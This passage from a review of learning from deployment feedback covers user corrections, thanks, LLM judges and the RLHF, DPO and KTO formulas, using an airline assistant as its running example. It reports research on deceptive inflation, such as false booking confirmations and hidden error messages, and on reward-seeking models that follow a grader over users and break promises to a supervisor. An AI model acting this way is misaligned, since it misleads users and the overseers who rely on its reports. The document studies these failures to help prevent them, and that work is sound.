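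Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that such feedback is too noisy to use. They had two models revise 1,000 replies that real users had objected to. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the objection and 70% when it did not. For the smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

They also found a flaw in the usual way of measuring the benefit. A language model compared the revisions without seeing the objection. When only the revision based on the objection had fixed the problem, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The scoring may therefore explain some earlier disappointing results.

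The figures for real conversations need some caution, because a revision counted as "fixed" if it did what the user had asked for, and the automatic check agreed only weakly with a human annotator. The team ran a firmer test on 2,000 replies that they had deliberately damaged, so they knew what the errors were. In that test, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

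Repairing one reply is also easier than improving the model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that only 47.9% of the objections in real conversations would apply to all users who asked the same question. "No, the 19th" does not help the next passenger, who may want the 12th. To use the complaint for training, the developer has to work out from it that the assistant should have used the latest date.

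### Edits, message length, leaving and returning

An edit can be better than a correction because the user supplies the improved text. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which Gao and colleagues inferred users' preferences from their edits to a model's drafts. Users can edit only when the assistant produces something to change, such as a letter or a program, and the developer doesn't see the edits if the user copies the text elsewhere first. The parts a user leaves alone may still be wrong. For example, a passenger may fix the greeting in a compensation claim but overlook a wrong flight number.

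Whether a user continues a chat, and the length and tone of their next message, can indicate how they reacted to the chatbot's last reply. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used such signals from a public release of BlenderBot, a social chatbot that received 3.1 million user messages. For each signal, they trained a program to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted chance of producing the signal. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the chatbot's normal ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted qualities.

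| Reaction the program aimed for | Comparisons won minus lost (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, not negative in tone | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

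Aiming for any reply from the user gave no improvement and made the chatbot more controversial, perhaps because provoked people answer back. Aiming for long messages from users gave the largest gain in preference but made the chatbot unfriendly more often. Aiming for joy gave nearly as large a gain and halved the controversial replies. Joy may be a suitable aim for a social chatbot, but the airline assistant sometimes has to tell a customer truthfully that his ticket is not refundable, which rarely brings joy.

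A user's departure is hard to interpret by itself, because a customer may leave after making a booking or after giving up. In the creative product, 59.5% of chat users appeared to abandon their results, but that figure was too high because the software assigned a design exported after the user left the chat to a new session and counted the original one as abandoned. Leaving is more informative when it follows a complaint. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor attempt to put things right. They also found 756 cases in which users sent their next message too soon to have read the reply.

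Whether users return is a slower signal. Among users of Asta's report-writing tool, 62.3% came back after a report that a language model judged good and 54.7% after one it judged poor. Since more than half returned even after a poor report, a single return is weak evidence that the user was satisfied. It would be weaker still for an airline, because customers return when they next need to fly and may have no other airline on their route.

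### One robot, three rewards

Pang and colleagues compared signals using old conversations. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, had a robot learn from three signals while it talked to the public. The robot gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, during more than 1,400 encounters. It could speak at a slow, normal or fast rate and give concise or detailed answers, which made six settings. Thompson sampling, a standard method, chose a setting more often if it had worked well, while still trying the others. Each signal served as the reward in its own run of about 480 encounters.

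| What counted as success | Setting the robot used most | Setting with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with thanks or a farewell | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| The conversation had at least two exchanges | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

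The fast, detailed setting did best in the run that aimed to keep people talking, but in the run that aimed for thanks or a farewell, none of the eight conversations that used it ended with either. The exact ranking of the settings is uncertain because eight conversations is a small sample and each run had different visitors. Still, the overall pattern is a problem for a developer who treats ratings, polite endings and long conversations as interchangeable measures of satisfaction. For example, a visitor who can't follow a rapid explanation may well ask a second question, which lengthens the conversation without showing satisfaction.

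### When users thank a failure

People sometimes thank an assistant out of politeness or for trying, so thanks don't always mean that it helped. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to interpret users' reactions, with instructions to treat thanks for effort, settling for a result and silence as unclear. Praise can also reward the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

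Even when users' habits stay the same, how reliably their thanks indicate success depends on how good the system already is. Suppose users thank an assistant after 80% of its successes and 40% of its failures. The table compares 100 attempts by a weak assistant, which succeeds 20% of the time, with 100 by a good one, which succeeds 90% of the time.

| | Weak assistant | Good assistant |
|---|---|---|
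| Successes with thanks | 16 | 72 |
| Failures with thanks | 32 | 4 |
| Successes without thanks | 4 | 18 |
| Failures without thanks | 48 | 6 |

Users thank the weak assistant for 48 attempts, 32 of which (67%) are failures. They thank the good assistant for 76, only 4 of which (5%) are failures. A developer who trained the weak assistant to repeat whatever earned thanks would be training it mostly on failures, even though it needs correcting more than the good assistant does.

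A lack of thanks, by contrast, is a more reliable sign of failure with the weak assistant than with the good one. The weak assistant has failed in 48 of the 52 cases where users don't thank it (92%), while the good one has failed in only 6 of 24 (25%). So a developer with a weak system would do better to look for failures among the attempts without thanks than to copy the ones with thanks. With a good system, treating a lack of thanks as a failure would penalize three successes for every real failure.

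The total number of thanks is more reliable than any single thank-you. It rises from 48 to 76 as the success rate goes from 20% to 90%, so a developer could use it to compare two versions of the assistant. This works only if users thank the same share of successes, and the same share of failures, in both versions. If the new version is merely more charming, users may thank more of its failures.

### What users cannot see

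In the earlier cases, users could in principle have noticed the error, but in the false confirmation they see the same message whether or not the booking exists. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a system learns from raters who see only part of what it did. In the paper's model, raters use what they can see to form a belief about what happened, then judge the result by its average value under that belief.

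Suppose a real booking is worth 10 points to a customer, an honest report that the booking failed is worth 2, and a false confirmation is worth −5. If customers assume that 95% of confirmations are genuine, they value any confirmation at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25 points. When the booking system fails, the assistant can earn 2 points by admitting it or 9.25 by falsely confirming the booking. Customers would prefer the honest message only if they thought more than 53% of confirmations were false.

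The general result follows from the equation A = V + O − U, where A is the average value a policy appears to have, V is its true average value, and O and U are the average amounts by which raters overestimate and underestimate it. If training on ratings produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, then A is higher and V is lower, so O − U must be larger. This means that raters overestimate the new policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

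Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. Their example is an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages when an installation fails. The other case is overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to make its good work visible. An airline assistant might read out the full booking record after every step because customers would otherwise doubt its work. The theorem assumes that raters' views have no random element and that the system learns from unlimited comparisons. It doesn't cover how quickly a real system would reach such a policy, and it doesn't apply if the policy that earns the best ratings is also the best policy.

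Lang and colleagues show that a developer's attempt to correct for what customers can't see can fail even if the developer knows exactly what raters see and believe. Customers who valued a real booking at 9 points and a false confirmation at 14 would also give a confirmation 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 14 = 9.25 points. Their ratings would be identical to those of the customers above, so the developer couldn't tell from any number of ratings which group the airline has. In three of four toy tests with simulated raters, adjusting for the raters' beliefs led to the best policy, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

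The problem would disappear if customers knew precisely how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, because they would discount its confirmations by the right amount. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. A more practical remedy is for the airline to ask for the rating after the flight, when a passenger with a false booking has found out, although the error has already harmed the passenger by then.

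## What a judge can add to the user's reaction

On the evening of the chat, before passengers reach the airport, a judge with access to the booking records could find the confirmation that has no matching booking. But developers train judges offline too. A reward model learns from ratings of earlier replies, and a language model with scoring instructions has learned from much the same text as the assistant. The data that caused a fault in the assistant may also have left the judge unable to detect it.

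### Where a judge's advantage could come from

A judge can still correct the assistant if the judge has more evidence or learned from different data, or if checking a reply is easier than producing one.

More evidence helps a judge catch the date fault. The customer has not yet objected when the assistant offers a seat on the 12th, but a judge that scores the turn afterwards can read the reply, "No, the 19th". For the false confirmation, whether more evidence helps depends on what the judge is given. The tool log contains information the customer didn't have, but the assistant could already see the "ok" and the lack of a booking reference when it wrote the confirmation. Looking up the booking in the database gives the judge a fact that neither the customer nor the assistant had.

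The log might be enough for the judge if checking a reply is easier than producing one. The assistant has to follow the conversation, choose commands and word a reply, while the judge only has to check whether the log contains a booking reference. The experiment by Sethi and colleagues gives this idea some support, because their model rarely invented results once it had to state first whether retrieval had succeeded. It also suggests that the assistant could make this check itself before the customer reads the reply.

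To catch the refund error, a judge most needs data that the assistant lacked. If neither has the fare rules, and both learned from web pages about tickets that were mostly refundable, the judge will approve the wrong answer and its reward will strengthen the error. A judge trained on the airline's past refund decisions, or given the rules, would have grounds to mark the reply down.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured what a judge gains from seeing more than the dialogue. They tested 25 configurations of airline and retail agents in about 3,700 simulated conversations and measured success with a check based mainly on the database. Language models scored the conversations in two roles. As a supervisor, the judge read the tool calls and the customer's goal and scored mainly whether the agent had solved the problem within company policy. As a shopper, it read only the dialogue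 and scored how the conversation felt.

The agents failed in 40.2% of all conversations, 32.7% of those the shopper approved, and 20.0% of those the supervisor approved. Given one successful and one failed conversation, the supervisor would score the successful one higher about 73% of the time. The shopper would do so about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The two roles had different instructions as well as different evidence, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. The supervisor also had the customer's goal in writing, whereas an airline would have to infer it from the chat. The supervisor did less well on a harder sample of 150 conversations, 57.3% of which had failed. Of the conversations it approved in that sample, 47.6% had failed.

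Three people also rated these 150 conversations. Of the ones they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate for the whole sample. Two language models' scores correlated with the people's satisfaction ratings at 0.85 and 0.83. A judge can therefore agree closely with people and still not help find failed bookings.

The study also gives some support to the idea that checking a task is easier than doing it. As an agent, GPT-5.4 completed 77% of the tasks, while the best agent tested completed 87%. As a judge, it ranked the 25 configurations as accurately as any other model, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the true success rates. But these rankings average over many conversations, which hides mistakes about single ones. When two configurations' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the main judge preferred the worse one 31% of the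 time. A developer comparing an assistant before and after a small update will often see a difference of that size.

The four judges were trained by two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they tended to get the same pairs wrong, so averaging their scores left the error rate at 31%. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close to separate from noise worked better, cutting the error rate to 14.8% on the pairs that remained.

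### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a model that takes the conversation and a reply and returns a score, like the reward model in standard RLHF. It needs no reaction from the user, so it can score every reply, including the last one before the user leaves. What it can recognise depends on its training and any documents the developer supplies.

Another kind of judge only interprets the user's reaction. The judge in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reads what came after a reply, either the user's next message or a tool's output, and scores the reply +1, −1 or 0. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the next message contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a short hint for training. A message such as "Thanks, looks good" produces a reward but no hint.

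This judge only has to recognise "No, the 19th" as an objection, which a model can learn offline far more easily than an airline's fare rules. In line with this, a judge with 8 billion parameters gave results very similar to one with 4 billion. But the test was easy, because the users were simulated and had simple preferences, such as homework answers without bold type or numbered lists. The judge also can't detect anything the customer misses, so if the customer says thanks for a false confirmation, the assistant gets +1.

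A third kind checks the real outcome, like the database check in a benchmark. Unlike a benchmark's developers, an airline doesn't know what each customer wanted, but it can check whether the assistant's statements match its records. This check can catch a false confirmation but not the date fault, because a booking for the 12th is valid if the customer wanted the 12th.

Outcome checks also leave out much of what customers care about. In the study with 451 human customers, Zhou and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish full success from partial success or from a correct refusal. Participants rated efficiency and overall quality nearly the same whether or not the conversation had passed. Simpler technical checks miss even more. Bodhwani and colleagues found that 96.5% of failed conversations had ended normally, so a check for conversations that broke off early would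 have missed them.

Finally, a developer can pay people to read live conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' messages to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the messages can include sensitive personal information. A French summary, Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026), puts the number of contractors at several hundred. They score anonymised conversations from 1 to 7, partly to reduce excessive flattery. Users welcome flattery, so a reader who isn't being flattered has an advantage in judging it. However, this practice reduces users' privacy. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that under a ruling by the EU's top court, the company that collects the data must inform users.

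The table shows which of the airline assistant's faults each kind of judge could notice.

| Judge | Wrong date | False confirmation | Wrong refund advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that scores the reply from the chat alone | Yes, if it compares the dates | No | Only if it has the fare rules |
| Model that interprets the customer's reaction | Yes, if the customer objects | No | No, because the customer is pleased |
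| Check of the booking records | Only if it has the intended date | Yes | No |
| Human reviewer who reads the chat | Yes | Only with access to the records | Yes, if trained in the fare rules |

### A judge that asks when it is unsure

A judge can also learn from the system's own users. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a judge and a policy together during live telephone calls. The system gave information about roughly 150 restaurants in Cambridge. The callers were paid workers with a set task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its telephone number and address. The policy earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point per turn.

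The judge estimated whether each call had succeeded. A neural network first condensed the call into 64 numbers, which the researchers call *d*. The network had learned to do this offline from 8,565 recorded calls, by compressing each call and then reconstructing it, without using any ratings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then compared the new call with the calls that callers had already rated. It measured the similarity of two calls, *d* and *d′*, as

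p² × exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²),

where p and l are adjustable settings. Similar calls therefore influenced the estimate strongly and very different ones hardly at all. A further term allowed for careless ratings.

The comparison produced an estimate μ and a variance σ², which was large when few rated calls resembled the new one. The probability of success was Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this probability fell between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Otherwise it used the judge's verdict as the reward. It asked more readily during the first 50 calls.

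For a call with μ = 1.5, σ² might be 0.25 if the call resembles many rated calls. The probability is then 91%, and the system doesn't ask. If the call resembles few rated calls, σ² might be 3, which lowers the probability to 77%, and the system asks.

Su and colleagues compared this judge with three other ways of deciding whether a call had succeeded. They trained three policies with each method and averaged the results. The table shows the share of calls that callers rated successful at two stages of training.

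| Source of the verdict | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, used only if it matched a check of the set task | 85.0% | – |
| Judge trained offline on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0% | – |
| Caller's rating every time | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Judge that asked when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The judge that requested ratings when its predictions were uncertain needed 454 in 2,550 calls, or 18%. In the later stage, policies trained with it did significantly better than those trained on every caller's rating. Su and colleagues attribute this to its handling of careless ratings, since one odd rating counts for less when many similar calls received the opposite rating.

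This is good evidence that a system can learn from fewer ratings, but weaker evidence for the strong form of the claim, because the judge trained offline on simulated calls came within 2.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The judge also missed many failures. In the 2,096 calls it scored without asking the caller, callers considered 204 to be failures, and the judge recognised only 52% of them. It therefore rewarded about 98 failed calls as successes. Having the judge ask when it is unsure can't solve this, because it was confident about those calls.

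This experiment also measured success by the caller's own rating, which the judge had learned to predict. Su and colleagues describe a caller who forgot to ask for the address and still reported success. On the airline's system, a call that ended in a false confirmation would probably look much like a successful one. The judge would predict success with high confidence and wouldn't request a rating, and the customer would have reported success if asked.

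### How closely language-model judges match users

Many recent judges are general language models, and their reported agreement with people varies widely, partly because studies compare them with different people.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared judges' ratings with users' own. They used 6,474 replies from the collection of Chinese planning conversations described earlier, each rated from 1 to 5 by the person who received it. A model with 8 billion parameters predicted the ratings from the conversations, but its predictions correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, depending on its instructions. When it also had a summary of how the same user had rated replies in other kinds of task, the correlation rose to 0.36.

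Much of that improvement probably came from learning how strict each user was, since simply reusing the score the user had given to a similar earlier reply produced a correlation of 0.33. The summary did help the judge find dissatisfied users. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.37 with the summary and 0.17 to 0.30 without it. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a correlation of 0.42 in a smaller test with 20 users, so the small model may account for some of the weakness.

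Judges agree much more closely with outside readers, or with several people's combined scores, than with the individual user. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model's satisfaction scores for real coding conversations matched manual review in over 87% of cases. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) compares a judge with people's combined scores and reports agreement of 0.74 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as people's agreement with one another. A judge may therefore be good at predicting how a typical reader would rate a conversation, but poor at predicting what a particular user thought of a particular reply. The typical reader's view may be enough to fix a fault that affects everyone, but it won't reveal that an explanation which suits most passengers has confused one of them.

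People's agreement with one another can also be a low standard for a judge to meet. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose the more satisfying of two dialogues. They agreed with the language-model judges 59.0% of the time and with one another only 47.4%. The annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the two judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A developer who trained on the judges' verdicts would teach the assistant preferences that people often don't have.

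Judges also tend to rate factual correctness more generously than people do. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy using passages retrieved from policy documents. GPT-5.4, as the judge, and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores were close for whether the answers kept to the retrieved passages (1.667 from the judge and 1.632 from people). The judge's average for correctness was 1.442, compared with 1.240 from people, and agreement on individual answers was barely better than chance, at 0.144 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

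The judge could check an answer against the retrieved passages. But an answer can follow a passage faithfully and still be wrong if the search found the wrong passage, which may partly explain why the judge's assessments were generous. The airline would have the same problem if the assistant and the judge both used the rules for flexible tickets when the customer had a ticket in the cheapest class.

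Judges may also favour models from their own family. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge from Anthropic's Claude family with an OpenAI judge. After accounting for how the two judges differed on other agents, they found that the Claude judge scored agents built on Claude models about 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. If this bias adds the same amount to every reply's score, it cancels out in training that compares one model's attempts with each other. It would still distort a choice between two companies' models, or the results of applying a fixed pass mark.

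### When training favours the judge over the user

When a judge and a user prefer different replies, training on the judge's score rewards the assistant for following the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether reinforcement learning makes this a general habit. The paper defines reward-seeking as a model basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader, or judge, rewards. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number alongside stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

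Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader's preferences and one that follows the user's behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers subtracted the second copy's share of programs with single quotation marks from the first copy's. A positive result meant the model's code followed the grader's preference more than the users'.

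The researchers needed both the grader's and the users' preferences in the documents because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared them. To check the method, they applied it to models they had each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

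The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports results for four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader's preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those three, the results changed much less over training.

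Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The latest version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after training on documents stating the reverse. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

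The increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. None of those tasks was a customer-service conversation, and the safety training that developers normally add could change the result. Still, following the grader earns reward in almost any task, which is an obvious reason to expect training to encourage it.

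This makes the judge's evidence even more important for the airline. If the judge reads only the chat, an assistant that has learned to satisfy it could earn more reward by writing more convincing confirmations, but it would have to make a real booking to satisfy a judge that checks the database. Even with the database check, Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may behave differently where no grader is present. The airline would therefore need to look up some bookings from conversations that gave the assistant no sign of being scored.

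## How feedback changes the model, and how this differs from training on hired raters' preferences

Suppose the airline has collected a few hundred thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a judge's scores and many messages such as "No, the 19th". The assistant will keep making the same mistakes until the developer uses this feedback to change the model's parameters. Most methods for doing so adapt standard RLHF and share several of its weaknesses.

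### The mathematics of standard RLHF

In standard RLHF, the developer fits the reward model to hired raters' choices between two replies. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the replies' scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model gives a 73% probability that the rater chose A. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the choices to which the model gave a low probability change it most. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to the score of every reply to the same prompt would not change the model's predictions.

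In the next step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO* that without a penalty, the model might gain reward but lose qualities such as grammatical text.

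The policy that maximises this expression multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the booking system returns no reference, and the starting model falsely confirms the booking 1% of the time and otherwise reports the failure. If the reward model scores the false confirmation two points higher, the best policy gives the false confirmation 7% of the time with β = 1 and 36% of the time with β = 0.5. The penalty limits how far a mistaken reward can change the model, but it doesn't correct the reward.

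Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal, under certain conditions, without a separate reward model. It takes a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ and reduces the loss

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training therefore makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

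### Hired raters and users

A developer can manage hired raters in ways it can't manage customers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, from 2020, describes how the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. The company trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with its researchers. An airline could similarly pay raters to look up fare rules, but they would have to guess what a passenger wanted, including details the passenger knows, such as the right date.

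Hired raters may check very little. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had raters chat with an early Anthropic assistant about any text-based task. The raters saw two replies at each turn and continued the conversation with the one they chose. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of comparisons. The researchers had told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking. Raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work, even though they could have found the error with one click.

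The reward model had the same weakness. In one test, it scored a detailed explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest "I don't know".

Users make more varied requests than hired raters do, though the difference need not be large. Jin and colleagues sampled 500 requests from each of three datasets and measured the average distance in meaning between requests within each sample. It was 0.865 in WildChat, the collection of real chats, 0.751 in the data from Bai and colleagues' project, and 0.848 in another set of annotated preferences.

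| | Standard RLHF | Repeated RLHF with fresh ratings | Deployment feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Hired raters | Hired raters | Users, or a judge that scores their conversations |
| On which prompts | A fixed collection | Tasks raters bring to the latest model | Users' own requests |
| Form of the judgement | Choice between two replies | Choice between two replies | Usually a rating of one reply, or the user's next message |
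| What the rater can check | The text, and facts the developer pays them to look up | The same | Whether the reply met their need, and sometimes what happened later |
| Which model wrote the replies | Often an older one | One at most a few weeks old | The one in service when the user reacted |

The feedback in the last column is fresh only until the next update. If the airline trains next month's assistant on this month's ratings, those ratings will also be about an older model.

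*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect and use feedback efficiently and without bias. Feedback from users instead of hired raters still comes from an unrepresentative group.

### Collecting new ratings every week

A reward model trained on the starting model's replies has few excellent examples in its training data. As reinforcement learning improves the policy, the reward model has to score kinds of replies it wasn't trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how the reward model's scores can then stop matching people's preferences.

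Bai and colleagues gave raters new versions of the assistant roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them and used it to train a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, so they gave raters several versions at once to keep the data varied.

They then tested whether the new comparisons helped beyond adding more data. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of an early model's replies. The other learned from the same number, about 15,000 each from the early model, a system that picked the best of several replies (usually 16), and the weekly versions. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

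The replies in the mixture were both newer and better, so the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the raters probably improved during the project too. Still, this is good evidence that the choice of replies to rate matters, and deployment feedback has the same advantage when the developer uses it promptly.

Raters' choices also became harder to predict as the assistant improved. The final reward model predicted them correctly 74% of the time on the early model's replies and 67% on those from the weekly versions. An airline with a good assistant should expect something similar, since passengers will find fewer obvious differences between replies.

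*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta used a similar weekly cycle for its Llama 2 model. But new replies do not need new human judgements. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues had a model trained on existing preferences judge each new set of replies, because human judgements were too expensive for open-source projects. They report state-of-the-art results. So comparing an assistant trained on deployment feedback with one trained once on old data would overstate the value of users' feedback, because a model acting as judge can provide part of the same benefit.

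### Over-optimising a proxy

Whoever the raters are, the model learns from a proxy for what they want. Lambert calls reinforcement learning a very strong optimiser, which pushes a model towards whatever scores highly on its scoring function. Up to a point, raising the score also makes the replies better.

OpenAI trained versions of its summarising model to maximise the reward model's score, some more strongly than others, and asked raters to evaluate the summaries. Moderate training helped, but too much made the summaries worse. For a post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, the over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and became less coherent from there. Raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, so even the good models learned to write summaries of the maximum length. People preferred the larger model's summaries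 to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length.

Bai and colleagues looked for the point where this begins. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one to train the policy. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Both models learned from the same group of raters, so the test could not reveal errors they shared, such as scoring replies with dead links too highly.

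*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, so the researchers could measure the "true" reward exactly. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at any given distance from the start. In that experiment, stopping training earlier would have worked about as well.

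More feedback delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, training can't improve the average true reward by more than

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the replies' true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, 20,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.5 standard deviations and two million allow at most 4.6, so a hundred times as much feedback raises the limit by only a third. The formula also gives a rough rule for how far to train. With 20,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 6, so a KL divergence above 6 cannot raise the limit and increases the risk of over-optimisation.

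Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This weakens the argument that deployment feedback must be better because there is so much of it.

The limit assumes that the developer chooses which replies to compare before seeing any ratings. It therefore doesn't apply to a developer who improves the assistant, collects reactions to the new replies and repeats the process. The proof allows for careless ratings but not for ratings that consistently favour the wrong reply. If most customers prefer the wrong refund advice, more ratings only make the reward model more likely to score that advice above the correct advice.

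### Learning from single ratings

Users rarely see two replies to the same message, so the airline can't apply the Bradley–Terry formula to their ratings directly. It can instead train a classifier that uses the conversation and the reply to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, and use that prediction as the reward. Meta, for example, has trained a reward model to predict users' "Love" reactions.

A single rating also depends on the request. Customers who ask about refunds may press thumbs-down whatever the assistant says, because they are about to lose money. In a paired comparison, both replies concern the same refund, so the customer's bad mood cancels out. A classifier trained on single ratings, however, will learn to score refund conversations low. This does little harm if training compares several attempts at the same request, since all of them start from the same low score, but it does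 more if the developer uses the scores to choose whole conversations for the assistant to imitate, because the selection will then leave out polite replies about refunds.

The alternative is to train on the ratings without a separate reward model. *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, describes a way to do this with any collection of good and bad replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, since most feedback in practice is unpaired. For each reply, the method calculates how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

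q = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

It compares q with a baseline z, an estimate of how far the model has moved in general. The loss is

- w⁺ × (1 − σ(β(q − z))) for a reply that the user liked,
- w⁻ × (1 − σ(β(z − q))) for a reply that the user disliked.

Reducing the loss makes liked replies more likely and disliked replies less likely, compared with the baseline. The weights w⁺ and w⁻ compensate for unequal numbers of liked and disliked replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the liked replies should usually have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. If the airline has 200 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, each thumbs-down should therefore count about 7 to 10 times as much as a thumbs-up.

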